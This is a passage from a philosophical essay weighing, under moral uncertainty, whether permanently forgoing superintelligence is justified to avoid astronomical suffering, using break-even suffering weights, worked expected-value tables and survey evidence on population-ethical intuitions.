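# Forgoing superintelligence to avoid astronomical suffering: what follows under moral uncertainty

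## The choice and the moral views that bear on it

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) far beyond human ability. A civilisation that had it could settle other planets and run enormous numbers of digital minds, and might contain far more happiness than Earth has ever seen, or far more suffering. Forgoing superintelligence means permanently choosing not to build it while human civilisation continues. People who agree about what superintelligence might bring can still disagree about whether to build it, because moral views differ on how much happiness makes up for a given amount of suffering. How much extra weight on suffering, or how much confidence in views that give it extra weight, would make forgoing superintelligence the better choice?

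The idea has political support in late 2026. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar are pushing a bill to ban superintelligent AI in the United States, and that Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has proposed a law to slow development. Sanders and Casar's bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, sets a lower bar for superintelligence than "far beyond human ability", since it includes systems that only match human performance across a broad range of tasks. A ban in one country would leave other countries free to build it. The philosophical choice is simpler than anything a legislature faces because it is a single, permanent decision that binds everyone.

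### Suffering on an astronomical scale

Astronomical suffering is suffering that far exceeds all that has existed on Earth, and an s-risk is a risk of it. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *S-risks* (2017), a talk by the researcher Max Daniel, assesses risks by how many individuals the outcome would affect and how bad it would be for each of them. A fatal car crash is terrible for its victims but affects very few people. Factory farming affects a great many animals, and Daniel assumes that a hen in a battery cage has a life worse than no life at all. An s-risk would be roughly as bad for each victim as factory farming, but with vastly more victims.

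Such an outcome could happen without anyone intending it. The stock example in the field is an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. Daniel suggests that it might run simulations containing sentient beings, or create worker programs that learn through pain, much as people learn not to touch a hot plate. *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* by Anthony DiGiovanni calls these s-risks incidental because the suffering is a by-product of some other large project. Agential s-risks come from powerful agents who intend harm, for instance out of vengefulness. Natural s-risks come from processes that occur without any agent's intervention, like the suffering of wild animals.

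The numbers depend mostly on digital minds. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025) considers a case in which people mistake billions or even trillions of sentient AIs for non-sentient ones, and concludes that the AIs' suffering could exceed all the suffering humans have inflicted in history. Daniel's threshold is higher because it also includes everything animals have suffered in the wild. Philosophers disagree about whether digital minds can suffer, but Daniel's talk relies on the observation that most current theories of mind allow it in principle. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger thinks the possibility is serious enough to act on already. According to *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026), he has called for a global moratorium until at least 2050 on research that risks creating artificial consciousness. His reason is close to the one at issue here, but unlike his moratorium,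 forgoing superintelligence would be permanent.

An s-risk can also come true in a future that is good on the whole. Daniel's talk describes a hypothetical universe one quarter full of suffering and three quarters full of happiness. Depending on their moral views, some people would call that the fulfilment of humanity's potential and others would call it a catastrophe.

### How the views weigh happiness and suffering

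Classical utilitarianism ranks outcomes by total happiness minus total suffering, weighted equally. A suffering-focused view is any view that gives more weight to preventing suffering than to creating an equal amount of happiness. In *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*, the philosopher Toby Ord sorts these views by how much priority they give to preventing suffering.

The mildest of them, which Ord calls weak negative utilitarianism, still adds up happiness and suffering but gives suffering more weight. In its simplest form, the value of an outcome is H − wS, where H is total happiness, S is total suffering, and the suffering weight w is the number of units of happiness needed to offset one equal-sized unit of suffering. Classical utilitarianism is the case w = 1. If a classical utilitarian values a wholly happy universe at 100 and a wholly miserable one at −100, they value the universe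 that is three quarters happy and one quarter miserable at 75 − 25 = 50. Someone with a weight of 5 values that mixed universe at 75 − 125 = −50, and would rather it never came about.

Strict negative utilitarianism (Ord's "absolute" version) is at the other end. On this view, only suffering counts, so an outcome is worth −S. A thriving utopia is therefore no better than a drab world if neither contains any suffering. Ord thinks this implication alone is enough reason to reject the view.

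On lexical views, too, no amount of happiness can outweigh suffering of a certain severity, but happiness still counts for something. The name comes from dictionary order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. In the most extreme version, no amount of happiness outweighs even a pinprick, and happiness only breaks ties between outcomes with equal suffering. On a lexical threshold view, happiness can outweigh a pinprick, but there is some amount of suffering that no happiness can outweigh. No finite w reproduces either version, because a large enough H would always outweigh the suffering.

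DiGiovanni also cites the Asymmetry as a reason to put s-risks first. This is the view that it is bad to create someone whose life holds more suffering than happiness, but at best neutral to create someone whose life is good. Since most of the beings in a cosmic future would be new, someone who holds this view would give little weight to the happy lives and full weight to the miserable ones, even if they care a good deal about the happiness of people who already exist.

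Common-sense morality is the set of judgements that most people share before they adopt a theory, and it has no formula. These judgements include that killing people is far worse than failing to create them, and that staking everything on a long shot is reckless. DiGiovanni also reports that, on commonly held views, each additional miserable life is just as bad however many there are already, whereas each additional happy life adds less than the one before.

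Ord points out a problem for all the weighted views. Happiness and suffering have no obvious natural unit, so it is unclear what "equal-sized" could mean. Measuring both by how morally good or bad they are makes a unit of each matter equally by definition, so w can only be 1. The alternative is to measure them by how much they add to or take from a person's wellbeing, but Ord argues that the weighted view then implies that it is wrong to allow trades that everyone wants. Suppose each person would gladly accept 5 units of suffering for 10 of happiness. With w = 10, the sum is 10 − 50 = −40, so it would be wrong to let them make this trade.

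Contestabile (2016), in *Why I'm (Not) a Negative Utilitarian*, grants that this refutes any weighting that overrides people's own trade-offs. On the revised view, each person weighs happiness against suffering within their own life as they see fit, and suffering gets extra weight only when one person's bad life is compared with another's good one. This seems a fair repair, and it suits s-risk scenarios well because the beings who suffer in them are mostly not the ones who flourish, so they have not chosen to accept suffering in exchange for their own happiness.

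Benthamite, an online commentator, answers the puzzle about units more directly. He or she defines one unit of happiness as that of the happiest brain that could be built from a fixed number of elementary particles, and one unit of suffering as that of the most miserable brain that could be built from the same particles. This gives w a definite meaning, but it also makes w depend partly on what kinds of minds physics allows, and nobody knows much about that. The wider merits of these views are also still disputed. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"* calls several of Ord's claims about negative utilitarianism misleading.

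### A worked example

A small example with fixed numbers lets us compare the views on the same case. The numbers are illustrations rather than estimates, and a reader who finds them too optimistic or too pessimistic can replace them and redo the calculations.

Values are measured relative to forgoing superintelligence, which is set at 0. A flourishing future is worth +100 and a future of astronomical suffering −100, on a scale that treats happiness and suffering equally. Building superintelligence now gives a 50% chance of flourishing, a 5% chance of astronomical suffering and a 45% chance of an outcome near 0, which includes human extinction. Building it later, with safeguards, gives a 40% chance of flourishing, a 0.5% chance of astronomical suffering and otherwise an outcome worth 0. The chance of flourishing is 10 percentage points lower to account for anything that might go wrong while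 waiting, such as civilisation collapsing before it builds superintelligence.

| Option | Flourishing (+100) | Near 0 | Astronomical suffering (−100) | Score: classical utilitarianism | Score: strict negative utilitarianism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 50% | 45% | 5% | 45 | −5 |
| Build later, with safeguards | 40% | 59.5% | 0.5% | 39.5 | −0.5 |
| Forgo | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

Each score is an expected value, the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A classical utilitarian scores building now at 0.5 × 100 − 0.05 × 100 = 45. A strict negative utilitarian counts only the suffering and scores it at −5. The two views rank the options in opposite orders, with building later in the middle of both.

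The example is simpler than any real future would be, since its flourishing outcome contains no suffering and its terrible outcome contains no happiness. If the flourishing future contained even one unit of suffering, building later would score −0.9 for a strict negative utilitarian instead of −0.5, because a 40% chance of that unit subtracts 0.4. We also can't simply compare the 45 in one column with the −5 in the other, because whether a point means as much on one theory as on the other is a separate and hard question.

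### Why forgoing is not extinction

Much of the writing on these questions compares human survival with human extinction. Forgoing superintelligence leaves humanity alive, but it has the same value in the table, 0, as outcomes in which everyone dies. This is because the difference between them rounds to 0 on the cosmic scale.

Suppose that a flourishing future with superintelligence would hold a billion times as much happiness as human civilisation would ever have without it. If the flourishing future is worth 100 points, the whole human future without superintelligence is worth 0.0000001. Assuming that ordinary lives are good on balance, a classical utilitarian prefers forgoing superintelligence to extinction. But this preference is negligible compared with a change of one percentage point in the chance of flourishing, because forgoing and extinction both lose the far more valuable future.

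The usual definition of existential risk has the same feature. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it to cover extinction and anything else that permanently and drastically curtails the potential of intelligent life from Earth. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an article on priorities for the long-term future, stresses that human extinction is neither necessary nor sufficient for an existential catastrophe. If a peaceful civilisation gave up superintelligence for good, that could arguably count as an existential catastrophe even if nobody died.

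This is bizarre by the standards of common sense. Extinction would kill everyone now alive, while forgoing superintelligence would let them, and their grandchildren after them, go on with their lives. Forethought describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion wonderfully happy people living in freedom and peace, with nature restored. It says that, by ordinary intuitions, nobody should trade a guarantee of that world for a 99.9% risk of painless extinction and a 0.1% chance of something even better. Forgoing superintelligence does not guarantee a utopia, so Forethought's comparison is not the same choice, but the intuition shows how much ordinary morality values a future that is negligible on a cosmic scale.

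Strict negative utilitarians also distinguish the two outcomes, but they rank extinction above forgoing. Forgoing lets disease, factory farming and the suffering of wild animals continue, while extinction would end at least the suffering that depends on people. In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart turned this into the best-known objection to the view. As Ord retells it, a thoroughgoing negative utilitarian would support destroying the world, even by violent means. The objection does not apply to forgoing superintelligence, which harms nobody by violence, so someone who finds the case for destroying the world monstrous can still take the case for forgoing seriously.

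Forgoing superintelligence could deprive people now alive of cures for what will otherwise kill them. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026) considers only the interests of existing people and compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. His models suggest that, for these people, even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. So concern for people now alive can still favour building superintelligence, even though it ranks forgoing far above extinction.

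The value of 0 for forgoing also depends on the factual assumption that a civilisation without superintelligence stays small. If people could settle the galaxy slowly by other means, forgoing would have cosmic upsides and s-risks of its own, and the example would need different numbers.

### Moral and empirical uncertainty

Empirical uncertainty is uncertainty about what will happen, and moral uncertainty is uncertainty about how good or bad it would be. In the table, the percentages express empirical uncertainty, and moral uncertainty is about which of the two columns of scores to use. Two classical utilitarians with identical values can reach opposite conclusions about building superintelligence if they assign different probabilities to the outcomes. If one of them puts flourishing at 30% and astronomical suffering at 60%, building now scores 30 − 60 = −30, and that person should forgo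 superintelligence even without giving suffering extra weight.

Ord calls the corresponding position about present-day life "practically-negative" utilitarianism. Someone who holds it accepts that happiness and suffering matter equally but believes, in the strong version, that suffering outweighs happiness in all or most human lives. They may sound just like a negative utilitarian in conversation. But new evidence about how people's lives go could change their mind, while it wouldn't change a strict negative utilitarian's values.

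Lukas Gloor, a researcher on s-risks, also distinguishes moral views by what they prioritize, given what we know about the world. Downside-focused views mainly aim to make bad outcomes less likely, while upside-focused views mainly aim to bring about very good ones. Gloor classes classical utilitarianism as upside-focused because he thinks the future offers more room for creating happiness than for preventing suffering, so the label would change if that forecast did. Whether a view is downside-focused therefore depends on expectations about the future as well as on the moral view itself, unlike "suffering-focused," which describes only the moral view.

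The forecasts are poorly supported. The Center on Long-Term Risk talk argued that s-risks are not much less likely than extinction caused by AI. DiGiovanni writes that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than human extinction. Both claims can be true if only a small share of s-risks are of the worst kind, but neither supports a figure as definite as 5%.

### Three ways for suffering to gain influence

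Even with the probabilities fixed, suffering can dominate the choice for different reasons. The simplest is that a single moral view gives suffering more weight. A person who is certain that suffering deserves a weight of 50 has no moral uncertainty and can simply calculate whether building superintelligence now is still better than forgoing it.

Aversion to risk can lead someone who thinks happiness and suffering equally important to the same decision. Such a person would give up some expected value to avoid a gamble with a terrible worst case. Observers find it hard to tell this apart from giving suffering more weight. Contestabile discusses a person in New York who is offered a much better job in Chicago but must fly there and might die in a crash. Most people accept. A few decline at the same odds, and an observer may attribute that to excessive fear of risk. Contestabile suggests that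 they may instead feel suffering more strongly, so they assign the crash a much lower value and then calculate the same way as everyone else.

Two variations on the case can separate risk aversion from a heavy weight on suffering. In the first, the universe that is three quarters happy and one quarter miserable is offered as a certainty. Risk aversion gives no reason to refuse it, since nothing is left to chance, but a heavy enough weight on suffering does. In the second, the offer is a gamble between flourishing and instant, painless extinction. A risk-averse person may still refuse it, but the weight on suffering gives no reason to, because neither outcome involves suffering.

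Suffering can also gain influence through credence, which is a degree of belief in a claim or moral theory, from 0 to 1. Someone might have a credence of 0.8 in classical utilitarianism and 0.2 in strict negative utilitarianism. They think one of the two theories is true but have to act without knowing which. This is different from holding a third view that gives suffering moderate weight. DiGiovanni notes that, on several approaches to this problem, the right act may be one that does reasonably well on many views rather than the best one on the most probable view. In the example, building later is such an act, since it is the second choice on both theories. Whether it should be chosen for that reason depends on the rule for combining the theories and on how much credence negative utilitarianism has.

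## How much extra weight on suffering changes the verdict of a single view

Someone who holds a single weighted view can decide whether to build superintelligence using only their suffering weight w and a forecast of how much happiness and how much suffering it would add.

### The break-even weight

Let ΔH be the expected happiness that an option adds compared with forgoing superintelligence, and ΔS the expected suffering that it adds. The option is worth ΔH − wΔS, while forgoing is worth 0. Forgoing is the better choice when wΔS is larger than ΔH, which is to say when

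w > ΔH / ΔS.

The ratio on the right is the break-even weight. In the running example, building now adds 0.5 × 100 = 50 units of happiness and 0.05 × 100 = 5 units of suffering, so the break-even weight is 50/5 = 10. Building now is worth 50 − 25 = 25 to someone with a weight of 5 and 50 − 100 = −50 to someone with a weight of 20, who would rather forgo superintelligence than build it now.

Someone with a weight of 20 would not forgo superintelligence if they could build it later. Building later adds 40 units of happiness and only 0.5 units of suffering, so its break-even weight is 40/0.5 = 80, and at a weight of 20 it is worth 40 − 10 = 30. Building now and building later are equally good when 50 − 5w = 40 − 0.5w, which gives a weight of about 2.2. The best choice is therefore to build now if w is below 2.2, build later if w is between 2.2 and 80, and forgo superintelligence if w is above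 80. The break-even weight of 10 for building now matters only if nobody can build superintelligence more safely by waiting.

All of these thresholds depend heavily on the chance of astronomical suffering. If building now still has a 50% chance of flourishing, but the chance of astronomical suffering is 1% instead of 5%, the break-even weight for building now rises from 10 to 50. At 0.01%, it is 50/0.01 = 5,000.

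The thresholds fall if the flourishing future contains some suffering. If it contains 1 unit of suffering alongside the 100 units of happiness, building now adds another half unit of expected suffering. That is small compared with the 5 units from a 5% chance of catastrophe, but far more than the 0.01 units from a 0.01% chance.

| Chance of astronomical suffering if we build now | Break-even weight: no suffering in a flourishing future | 1 unit of suffering | 10 units of suffering |
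|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 9.1 | 5 |
| 1% | 50 | 33 | 8.3 |
| 0.01% | 5,000 | 98 | 10 |

Even if engineers eliminated the risk of catastrophe, the break-even weight could not exceed the ratio of happiness to suffering in the flourishing future. If that future contains 100 units of happiness and 10 of suffering, the ratio is 10. Waiting for safeguards then helps much less, because the break-even weight for building later falls from 80 to 40/4.5, or about 8.9. For people who give suffering a high weight, the amount of suffering in the flourishing future may matter more than the probability of the worst one.

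In *Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization*, Althaus makes the same kind of comparison for the choice between working to prevent human extinction and working to prevent s-risks. A person's "normative ratio" is how much more important they think it is to reduce bad things than to increase good ones. Their "expected ratio" is how much more good than bad they expect in the future. Someone with a normative ratio of 100 and an expected ratio of 1,000 should welcome the future and lean towards preventing extinction. If their normative ratio is higher than their expected ratio, preventing s-risks becomes more appealing.

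Althaus adds that such ratios mean little until someone specifies which goods and bads they compare. A hedonist and an AI that wants many paperclips and few spam emails could agree that the future will contain 1,000 times as much pleasure as suffering and 10 times as many spam emails as paperclips. The hedonist's expected ratio of goods to bads would be 1,000 to 1 and the AI's would be 1 to 10, although they make the same forecast.

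### Intensity and moral weight

Two people who would both demand ten hours of the best bliss to make up for one hour of the worst agony may have different reasons. One might think the agony is ten times as intense as the bliss, and that suffering and happiness of equal intensity count equally. The other might think the agony and the bliss are equally intense, but suffering matters ten times as much. In general, if agony is r times as intense as bliss, and suffering counts m times as much as happiness of equal intensity, it takes r × m hours of bliss to offset an hour of agony.

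The running example already measures outcomes by the size of the experiences in them, so w is only the moral multiplier m in that example. The assumption about intensity is in the value of −100, which implies that a civilisation's resources could produce as much misery as happiness. If they could produce ten times as much misery, the terrible future would hold 1,000 units of suffering. Building now would then add 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 units of expected suffering, and the break-even weight would fall to 1, so even a classical utilitarian would be indifferent between building now and forgoing.

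In human life, the worst pains seem stronger than the best pleasures. Tomasik (2015), in *Are Happiness and Suffering Symmetric?*, observes that most of us would not endure torture in exchange for any emotional experience of the same length. He takes an explanation from the researcher Carl Shulman. A fatal injury deprives an animal of all its future offspring at once, while the best single event can give it only a chance of one pregnancy, or some status that may help it find mates. Natural selection would therefore tend to favor making the worst experiences more intense than the best ones. An engineer designing a digital mind would not have to copy that imbalance.

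Tomasik compares the components of pain and pleasure to see whether a mind could feel both equally strongly. Many of the components look like opposites. Pain teaches an animal to avoid what it just did, while pleasure teaches it to do it again, and the thought "make it stop" has a counterpart in "make it continue". Hormones and other bodily responses don't have such clear opposites, but he doubts that they make up most of what is bad about suffering. He concludes that someone could plausibly build a mind whose pleasures were as intense as the pain of torture.

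The zero point between pleasure and suffering is hard to locate. Tomasik imagines a simple learning program that receives rewards between 0 and 1. If 0.5 is neutral, a pleasure of 0.2 can offset a pain of 0.2. But if 1 is neutral, nearly everything that happens to the program is suffering. We cannot tell from its behaviour alone which description is right.

By default, Shulman expected pleasure and pain to be symmetric in energy terms, so that the most pleasure obtainable per joule (H) equals the most pain obtainable per joule (D). The +100 and −100 in the running example rest on nearly the same assumption. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics* objects that Shulman does not justify this default. It also describes an Epicurean view on which the best possible state is the absence of any disturbance, so pleasure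 cannot exceed contentment. On that view, no pleasure could match the worst pain in any kind of mind.

The Center for Reducing Suffering also argues that intense suffering might persist for the same reason it evolved. If future minds compete, and the threat of agony motivates them better than the promise of bliss, those that suffer intensely may win. This seems to me the most practical of these objections, because it doesn't depend on settling what pleasure is. Even if engineers could build minds with equal capacities for bliss and agony, competition might still favor minds with a greater capacity for agony.

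Even if suffering and happiness were equally intense, the moral question of how much weight to give each would remain. Tomasik asks the reader to imagine a button that creates one tortured mind and two blissful ones, with the torture and the bliss about equally intense. He thinks it obvious that nobody should press it, and he suspects that at least half of people would agree. But refusing to press it implies only that w is above 2, far below the 10 needed to prefer forgoing superintelligence to building it now. Tomasik himself holds the much stronger view that no amount of happiness can make up for extreme torture.

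Someone who favours equal weights could explain the reluctance to press the button as a product of evolution. If people have only known pains that exceed their pleasures, they may struggle to imagine a bliss that matches torture. The Center for Reducing Suffering quotes DiGiovanni's answer that the intuition persists even in comparisons where the positive experience is clearly more intense. It adds that evolution could also have biased us in the other direction, since creatures that want to stay alive almost no matter what have a motive to believe that happiness makes up for suffering. These explanations give everyone some reason to doubt their intuitions, but we can't infer the correct weight from them.

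### What weights people actually give

The best evidence on how much weight people give to suffering comes from *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022), which reports nine experiments with 5,776 participants in total, nearly all of them Americans recruited through a website for small paid tasks. In the first experiment, the researchers asked participants to imagine a world of 1,000 people. Some were always extremely happy, with feelings like those of falling in love, and the rest were always extremely unhappy, with feelings like those of being tortured. The researchers asked what percentage would have to be happy for it to be better that this world exists than that it doesn't.

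The average answer among the 474 participants in the final sample was about 75%, or three happy people for each unhappy one. Half of them were asked instead how much of each person's time would have to be happy, and their average was nearly the same.

That ratio mixes intensity with moral weight, because participants may have thought torture more intense than falling in love. Caviola and colleagues tried to separate the two in further studies. In one, they used a scale from −100, the worst suffering imaginable, to +100, the best bliss imaginable, with −1 and +1 only slightly worse or better than neutral. In another, they used mild experiences and told participants that the happiness and suffering were exactly equally intense, and that the people experiencing them would regard an hour of each as neutral overall. They excluded the few participants who did not accept this.

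| Happy people's experience | Unhappy people's experience | Average share who must be happy | Happy people per unhappy person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like falling in love | Like being tortured | 76% | 3.1 |
| Extreme, on the scale | Extreme, on the scale | 72% | 2.6 |
| Mild, on the scale | Extreme, on the scale | 82% | 4.5 |
| Extreme, on the scale | Mild, on the scale | 62% | 1.6 |
| Mild, on the scale | Mild, on the scale | 65% | 1.8 |
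| Mild, exactly as intense as the suffering | Mild, exactly as intense as the happiness | 62% | 1.6 |

The last row comes closest to measuring moral weight alone, but participants disagreed a good deal even there. The most common answer was 51%, which is what a classical utilitarian would say, and 37% of participants answered either 50% or 51%. The average is higher because the others wanted more happiness, some of them much more.

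The two rows that pair extreme with mild experiences give reason for caution. If +1 and −100 are taken literally, a classical utilitarian needs 100 mildly happy people to offset one person in the worst suffering imaginable. Participants asked for only 4.5, which implies a suffering weight of about 0.05. On the same view, one person in perfect bliss offsets 100 slightly unhappy people. Participants wanted 1.6 blissful people for each slightly unhappy one, which implies a weight of about 160. Nobody is likely to hold both weights. Participants seem to have focused mainly on how many people were happy and adjusted only a little for how happy they were. If so, the modest ratios in the other rows may be weaker evidence about the moral weight of suffering than they appear.

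People's answers also depend on what researchers ask them to judge. In two other studies, participants considered adding a single person, either extremely happy or extremely unhappy, to an existing world or an empty one. They thought the happy person improved the world about as much as the unhappy one worsened it, so they showed no sign of giving suffering extra weight. This also counts against the Asymmetry as a description of popular opinion, since participants did not regard creating a happy person as neutral.

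In a study of whole civilisations, participants on average preferred 10,000 happy people to 1,000, but slightly preferred 1 billion to 10 billion. With unhappy people they always preferred the smaller population, and more strongly as the numbers grew. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* uses such findings to argue that ordinary moral views support giving priority to preventing the worst futures. The result suggests that a constant w may understate people's concern about suffering on a cosmic scale. However, Caviola and colleagues suspect that some participants were still worrying about overcrowding, despite instructions to assume there would be none.

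Responsibility makes a larger difference than scale. *Is There a Predominance of Suffering?* (Contestabile 2022, last revised 2026) describes a pilot study by the same research team. Participants could push a button to create a world with 10 people who generally suffer and some number of people who are generally happy. When asked how many happy people there would have to be before they pushed it, participants gave a median answer of 1,000, or 100 for each suffering person.

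Caviola and colleagues also report an older and much smaller pilot by the psychologists Paul Rozin and Edward Royzman, which had an even starker result. Its 14 participants could press a button that would give one person a minute of intense pain and ten others a minute of similarly intense pleasure. All refused, and all but one said that no number of people enjoying the pleasure would be enough.

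These differences would change the decision in the running example. A person with a weight of 1.6 builds now, a person with a weight of 3 builds later, and a person with a weight of 100 forgoes superintelligence. The 100 may be the wrong figure to use, even though building superintelligence is more like pushing a button than like judging a world that already exists. Contestabile considers two explanations for why people hesitate to push the button. They may think it wrong to cause harm, whatever good comes of it, or responsibility may make them empathise more with those who suffer. If the first explanation is right, the ratio of 100 partly measures a rule about actions, and using it as a suffering weight would be a mistake. Caviola and colleagues' preliminary studies lend this explanation some support, since participants demanded more happiness when asked about creating a population than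 when asked only about its value.

It is also unclear how far to trust these intuitions. In their final study, Caviola and colleagues compared a population of 1,000 people at −100 with the same population plus another 1,000 people at −90. Participants tended to judge the second population better because its average was higher, although it contained 1,000 more people in near-total misery. But when asked in general terms, they said it was bad to add unhappy people, even if those people were less unhappy than the average. Althaus still thinks that making decisions with numbers "pulled out of thin air" is often better than pulling the whole decision out of thin air. That is reasonable for someone working out their own weight on suffering, if they try several versions of the question and check whether their answers agree.

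### The expected balance of happiness and suffering

To apply a weight to superintelligence, we also need a forecast of ΔH and ΔS. *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, by Brauner and Grosse-Holz, contains the best-known optimistic forecast. They compare extinction with survival, which they define as humanity or its descendants colonising space, because nearly all the beings they expect to exist live in such futures. They do not discuss forgoing superintelligence, but doing so would give up the same vast future.

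Brauner and Grosse-Holz begin by imagining today's world spread across space. Most people seem to find their lives worth living, but most farmed animals live in conditions that probably make their lives worse than nothing. Wild animals far outnumber either group, and many die painfully soon after birth. The total depends on how much each animal counts. When animals are weighted by their number of neurons, the model gives the future a positive expected value, because human happiness dominates. When they are weighted by the square root of that number, which narrows the gap between large brains and small ones, the expected value is negative. The break-even weight on suffering therefore falls from above 1 to below 1, and a classical utilitarian's verdict changes, even though the forecasts of how animals live stay the same.

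Brauner and Grosse-Holz put more trust in an argument about what future agents will want. If those agents think carefully about morality, their aims should overlap with those we would reach by careful thought. If they don't, their aims will probably be unrelated to ours rather than opposed, since there are vastly more ways to differ from our values than to hold their exact opposite. Some future agents may deliberately create minds in bliss, but very few should want to create minds in agony. Minds designed for bliss or agony would contain far more happiness or suffering per unit of resources than minds designed to do a job, so deliberately creating even a small number of blissful minds could outweigh a lot of suffering caused by indifference.

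They conclude that space colonisation has negative expected value only on views that focus relatively strongly on preventing bad things, and that it seems positive on most views that judge outcomes by welfare, though not on an overwhelming majority of them. They don't say how much weight on suffering counts as strong. If the expected value is positive for someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally, ΔH/ΔS is above 1, but it could be 1.1 or 1,000. Someone who gives suffering three times the weight of happiness would judge the expected value negative at 1.1 and positive at 1,000.

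DiGiovanni accepts much of this for people who don't give suffering much more weight than happiness. He mainly disagrees about the values themselves, including the possibility that some suffering is too bad for any happiness to outweigh. He also gives reasons to expect a worse balance of happiness and suffering. Someone in 1921 who predicted that moral progress would prevent any great increase in the suffering caused by humans would have missed the rise of factory farming. Digital minds may seem even stranger to us than animals do, so people may be slower to care about them. DiGiovanni also suggests that a really good future might require many things to go right together, while a bad one might not need any special combination. If so, most futures could fall far short of the best ones and still contain a great deal of suffering.

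Much therefore depends on sentient tools, Brauner and Grosse-Holz's term for beings that powerful agents create to do work. Suppose that in the running example's flourishing future these tools outnumber the happy minds by ten to one, and each suffers one hundredth as intensely as a happy mind is happy. They add 10 units of suffering, which lowers the break-even weight for building now from 10 to 5. If the tools are instead happy at that same low intensity, the flourishing future contains 110 units of happiness and the break-even weight rises to 11. Brauner and Grosse-Holz hope that a little concern for such beings could help them a lot, since their creators could probably choose to make their lives pleasant. DiGiovanni worries that the creators won't care enough to do so.

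Two of Brauner and Grosse-Holz's other arguments need adjusting for a civilisation that gives up superintelligence. The first is that if humans die out, another species on Earth, an alien civilisation or an uncontrolled AI might colonise space instead, which could well be worse. If humans survive, no other species would take their place on Earth, and an AI ban that held would rule out the uncontrolled AI, so only the alien civilisation remains a possibility. The second argument is that survival keeps options open, because wiser descendants could decide against colonising space if they thought it was bad. Permanently forgoing superintelligence closes off an option, so this argument favours delaying it over giving it up for good. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think the benefit of keeping options open is modest, since agents wise enough to stop would probably have colonised space fairly well, while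 indifferent or malicious ones would not stop.

Contestabile estimates the balance of happiness and suffering among people alive now. He uses the Gallup World Poll, in which people in more than 150 countries rate their lives from 0, their worst possible life, to 10, their best. The average was 5.3 in the polls from 2005 to mid-2011 and 5.4 for 2023 to 2025. If 5 is neutral and every step counts equally, the earlier answers contain about 1.5 times as much happiness as suffering. Following Caviola and colleagues, Contestabile then gives suffering extra weight, from 1.5 times for the mildest to 3 times for the most severe, which makes it 58.6% of the weighted total. He thinks the true share is higher, because surveys tend to miss people who are homeless, displaced or very ill.

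Contestabile's result depends heavily on where a life stops being good. He discusses the philosopher William MacAskill's suggestion that life becomes worth living well below the middle of the ladder, perhaps at 1 or 2. With 2 as the neutral point, the same poll answers contain about 57 times as much happiness as suffering, rather than 1.5 times, and none of the weights in Caviola and colleagues' main studies would reverse the balance. Contestabile replies that people may prefer a life of moderate suffering to not existing at all, so a life worth continuing is not necessarily a happy one. The disagreement is over where to set zero, which was also a problem for Tomasik's learning program, and it changes the ratio independently of any forecast.

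Others doubt that anyone can make such forecasts. In *Axiological Cluelessness*, Kruus (2025) examines the assumption, common in arguments for preventing existential catastrophes, that the long-term future will be good on balance. He cites the psychologist Philip Tetlock's finding that experts' political and economic predictions approached chance about five years ahead. Some arguments for preventing extinction, however, assume that average lives will be good for between 100 million and 10 billion years. Kruus finds it probable that we are clueless in a weak sense, meaning that we know something about the future's net value but should still allow for our ignorance. He finds it plausible that we are clueless in a strong sense, meaning that our evidence for a good future is exactly as strong as our evidence for a bad one.

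Failed forecasts are better evidence for the weak form than for the strong one. They show that trends do not last, but Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue mainly from motives, claiming that agents with great power will more often want to create happiness than misery. That might still be true in a million years, even if nobody can predict anything else about the period. Kruus allows that someone might appeal to a lasting principle of human behaviour, but answers that such principles may also stop holding. That is possible, especially if the agents in charge are no longer human, but it does not by itself make a cruel future as likely as a kind one.

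If the strong form were right, expected happiness and expected suffering would be equal and the break-even weight would be 1. A classical utilitarian would then have no reason to prefer building superintelligence to forgoing it. A weight of 1.6 on suffering, the lowest average in Caviola and colleagues' comparisons of whole populations, would make forgoing it the better choice.

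## Views on which happiness cannot outweigh the worst suffering

People who hold lexical views have no finite break-even weight for the worst suffering, so no forecast of happiness, however large, would persuade them to accept more of that suffering. They can still rank the options by how much of the worst suffering they expect from each, and use happiness to break ties.

### Comparing amounts of severe suffering

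If all the suffering in the running example's terrible future is severe, building now brings 5 expected units of severe suffering and building later brings 0.5. The table shows 0 for forgoing superintelligence only because of rounding. A civilisation without superintelligence still has torture, severe burns and painful cancers, and wild animals eat each other alive. On a lexical view, this suffering matters more than all the happiness in the table, so the comparison must include the amount lost in rounding.

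Suppose that Earth's whole future without superintelligence holds 0.0000001 units of severe suffering, a billionth of what the terrible future holds. Forgoing superintelligence still looks far better than building it now, which brings 50 million times as much severe suffering in expectation. Building it could be better if it were safe enough and ended severe suffering on Earth. But even if it were certain to end that suffering whenever it didn't lead to catastrophe, the chance of catastrophe would have to be below one in a billion.

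The flourishing future would also have to be almost free of severe suffering. If it had a billion times as many lives as Earth would otherwise have, and severe suffering were a million times rarer among them, it would still contain 1,000 times as much severe suffering as a future without superintelligence. Someone with a lexical view would reject it even if it were certain.

### Five premises that lead to a lexical view

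Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, shows that a lexical view about whole lives follows from five premises that many people would accept. On this view, some tortured lives are so bad that adding even one to a population makes things worse, no matter how many happy lives come with it or how happy they are. Mogensen wants to find out what people have to give up if they reject this conclusion, and doesn't claim that it is true.

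- Completeness: of any two populations, one is at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Separability: adding the same lives to two populations never changes which of them is better.
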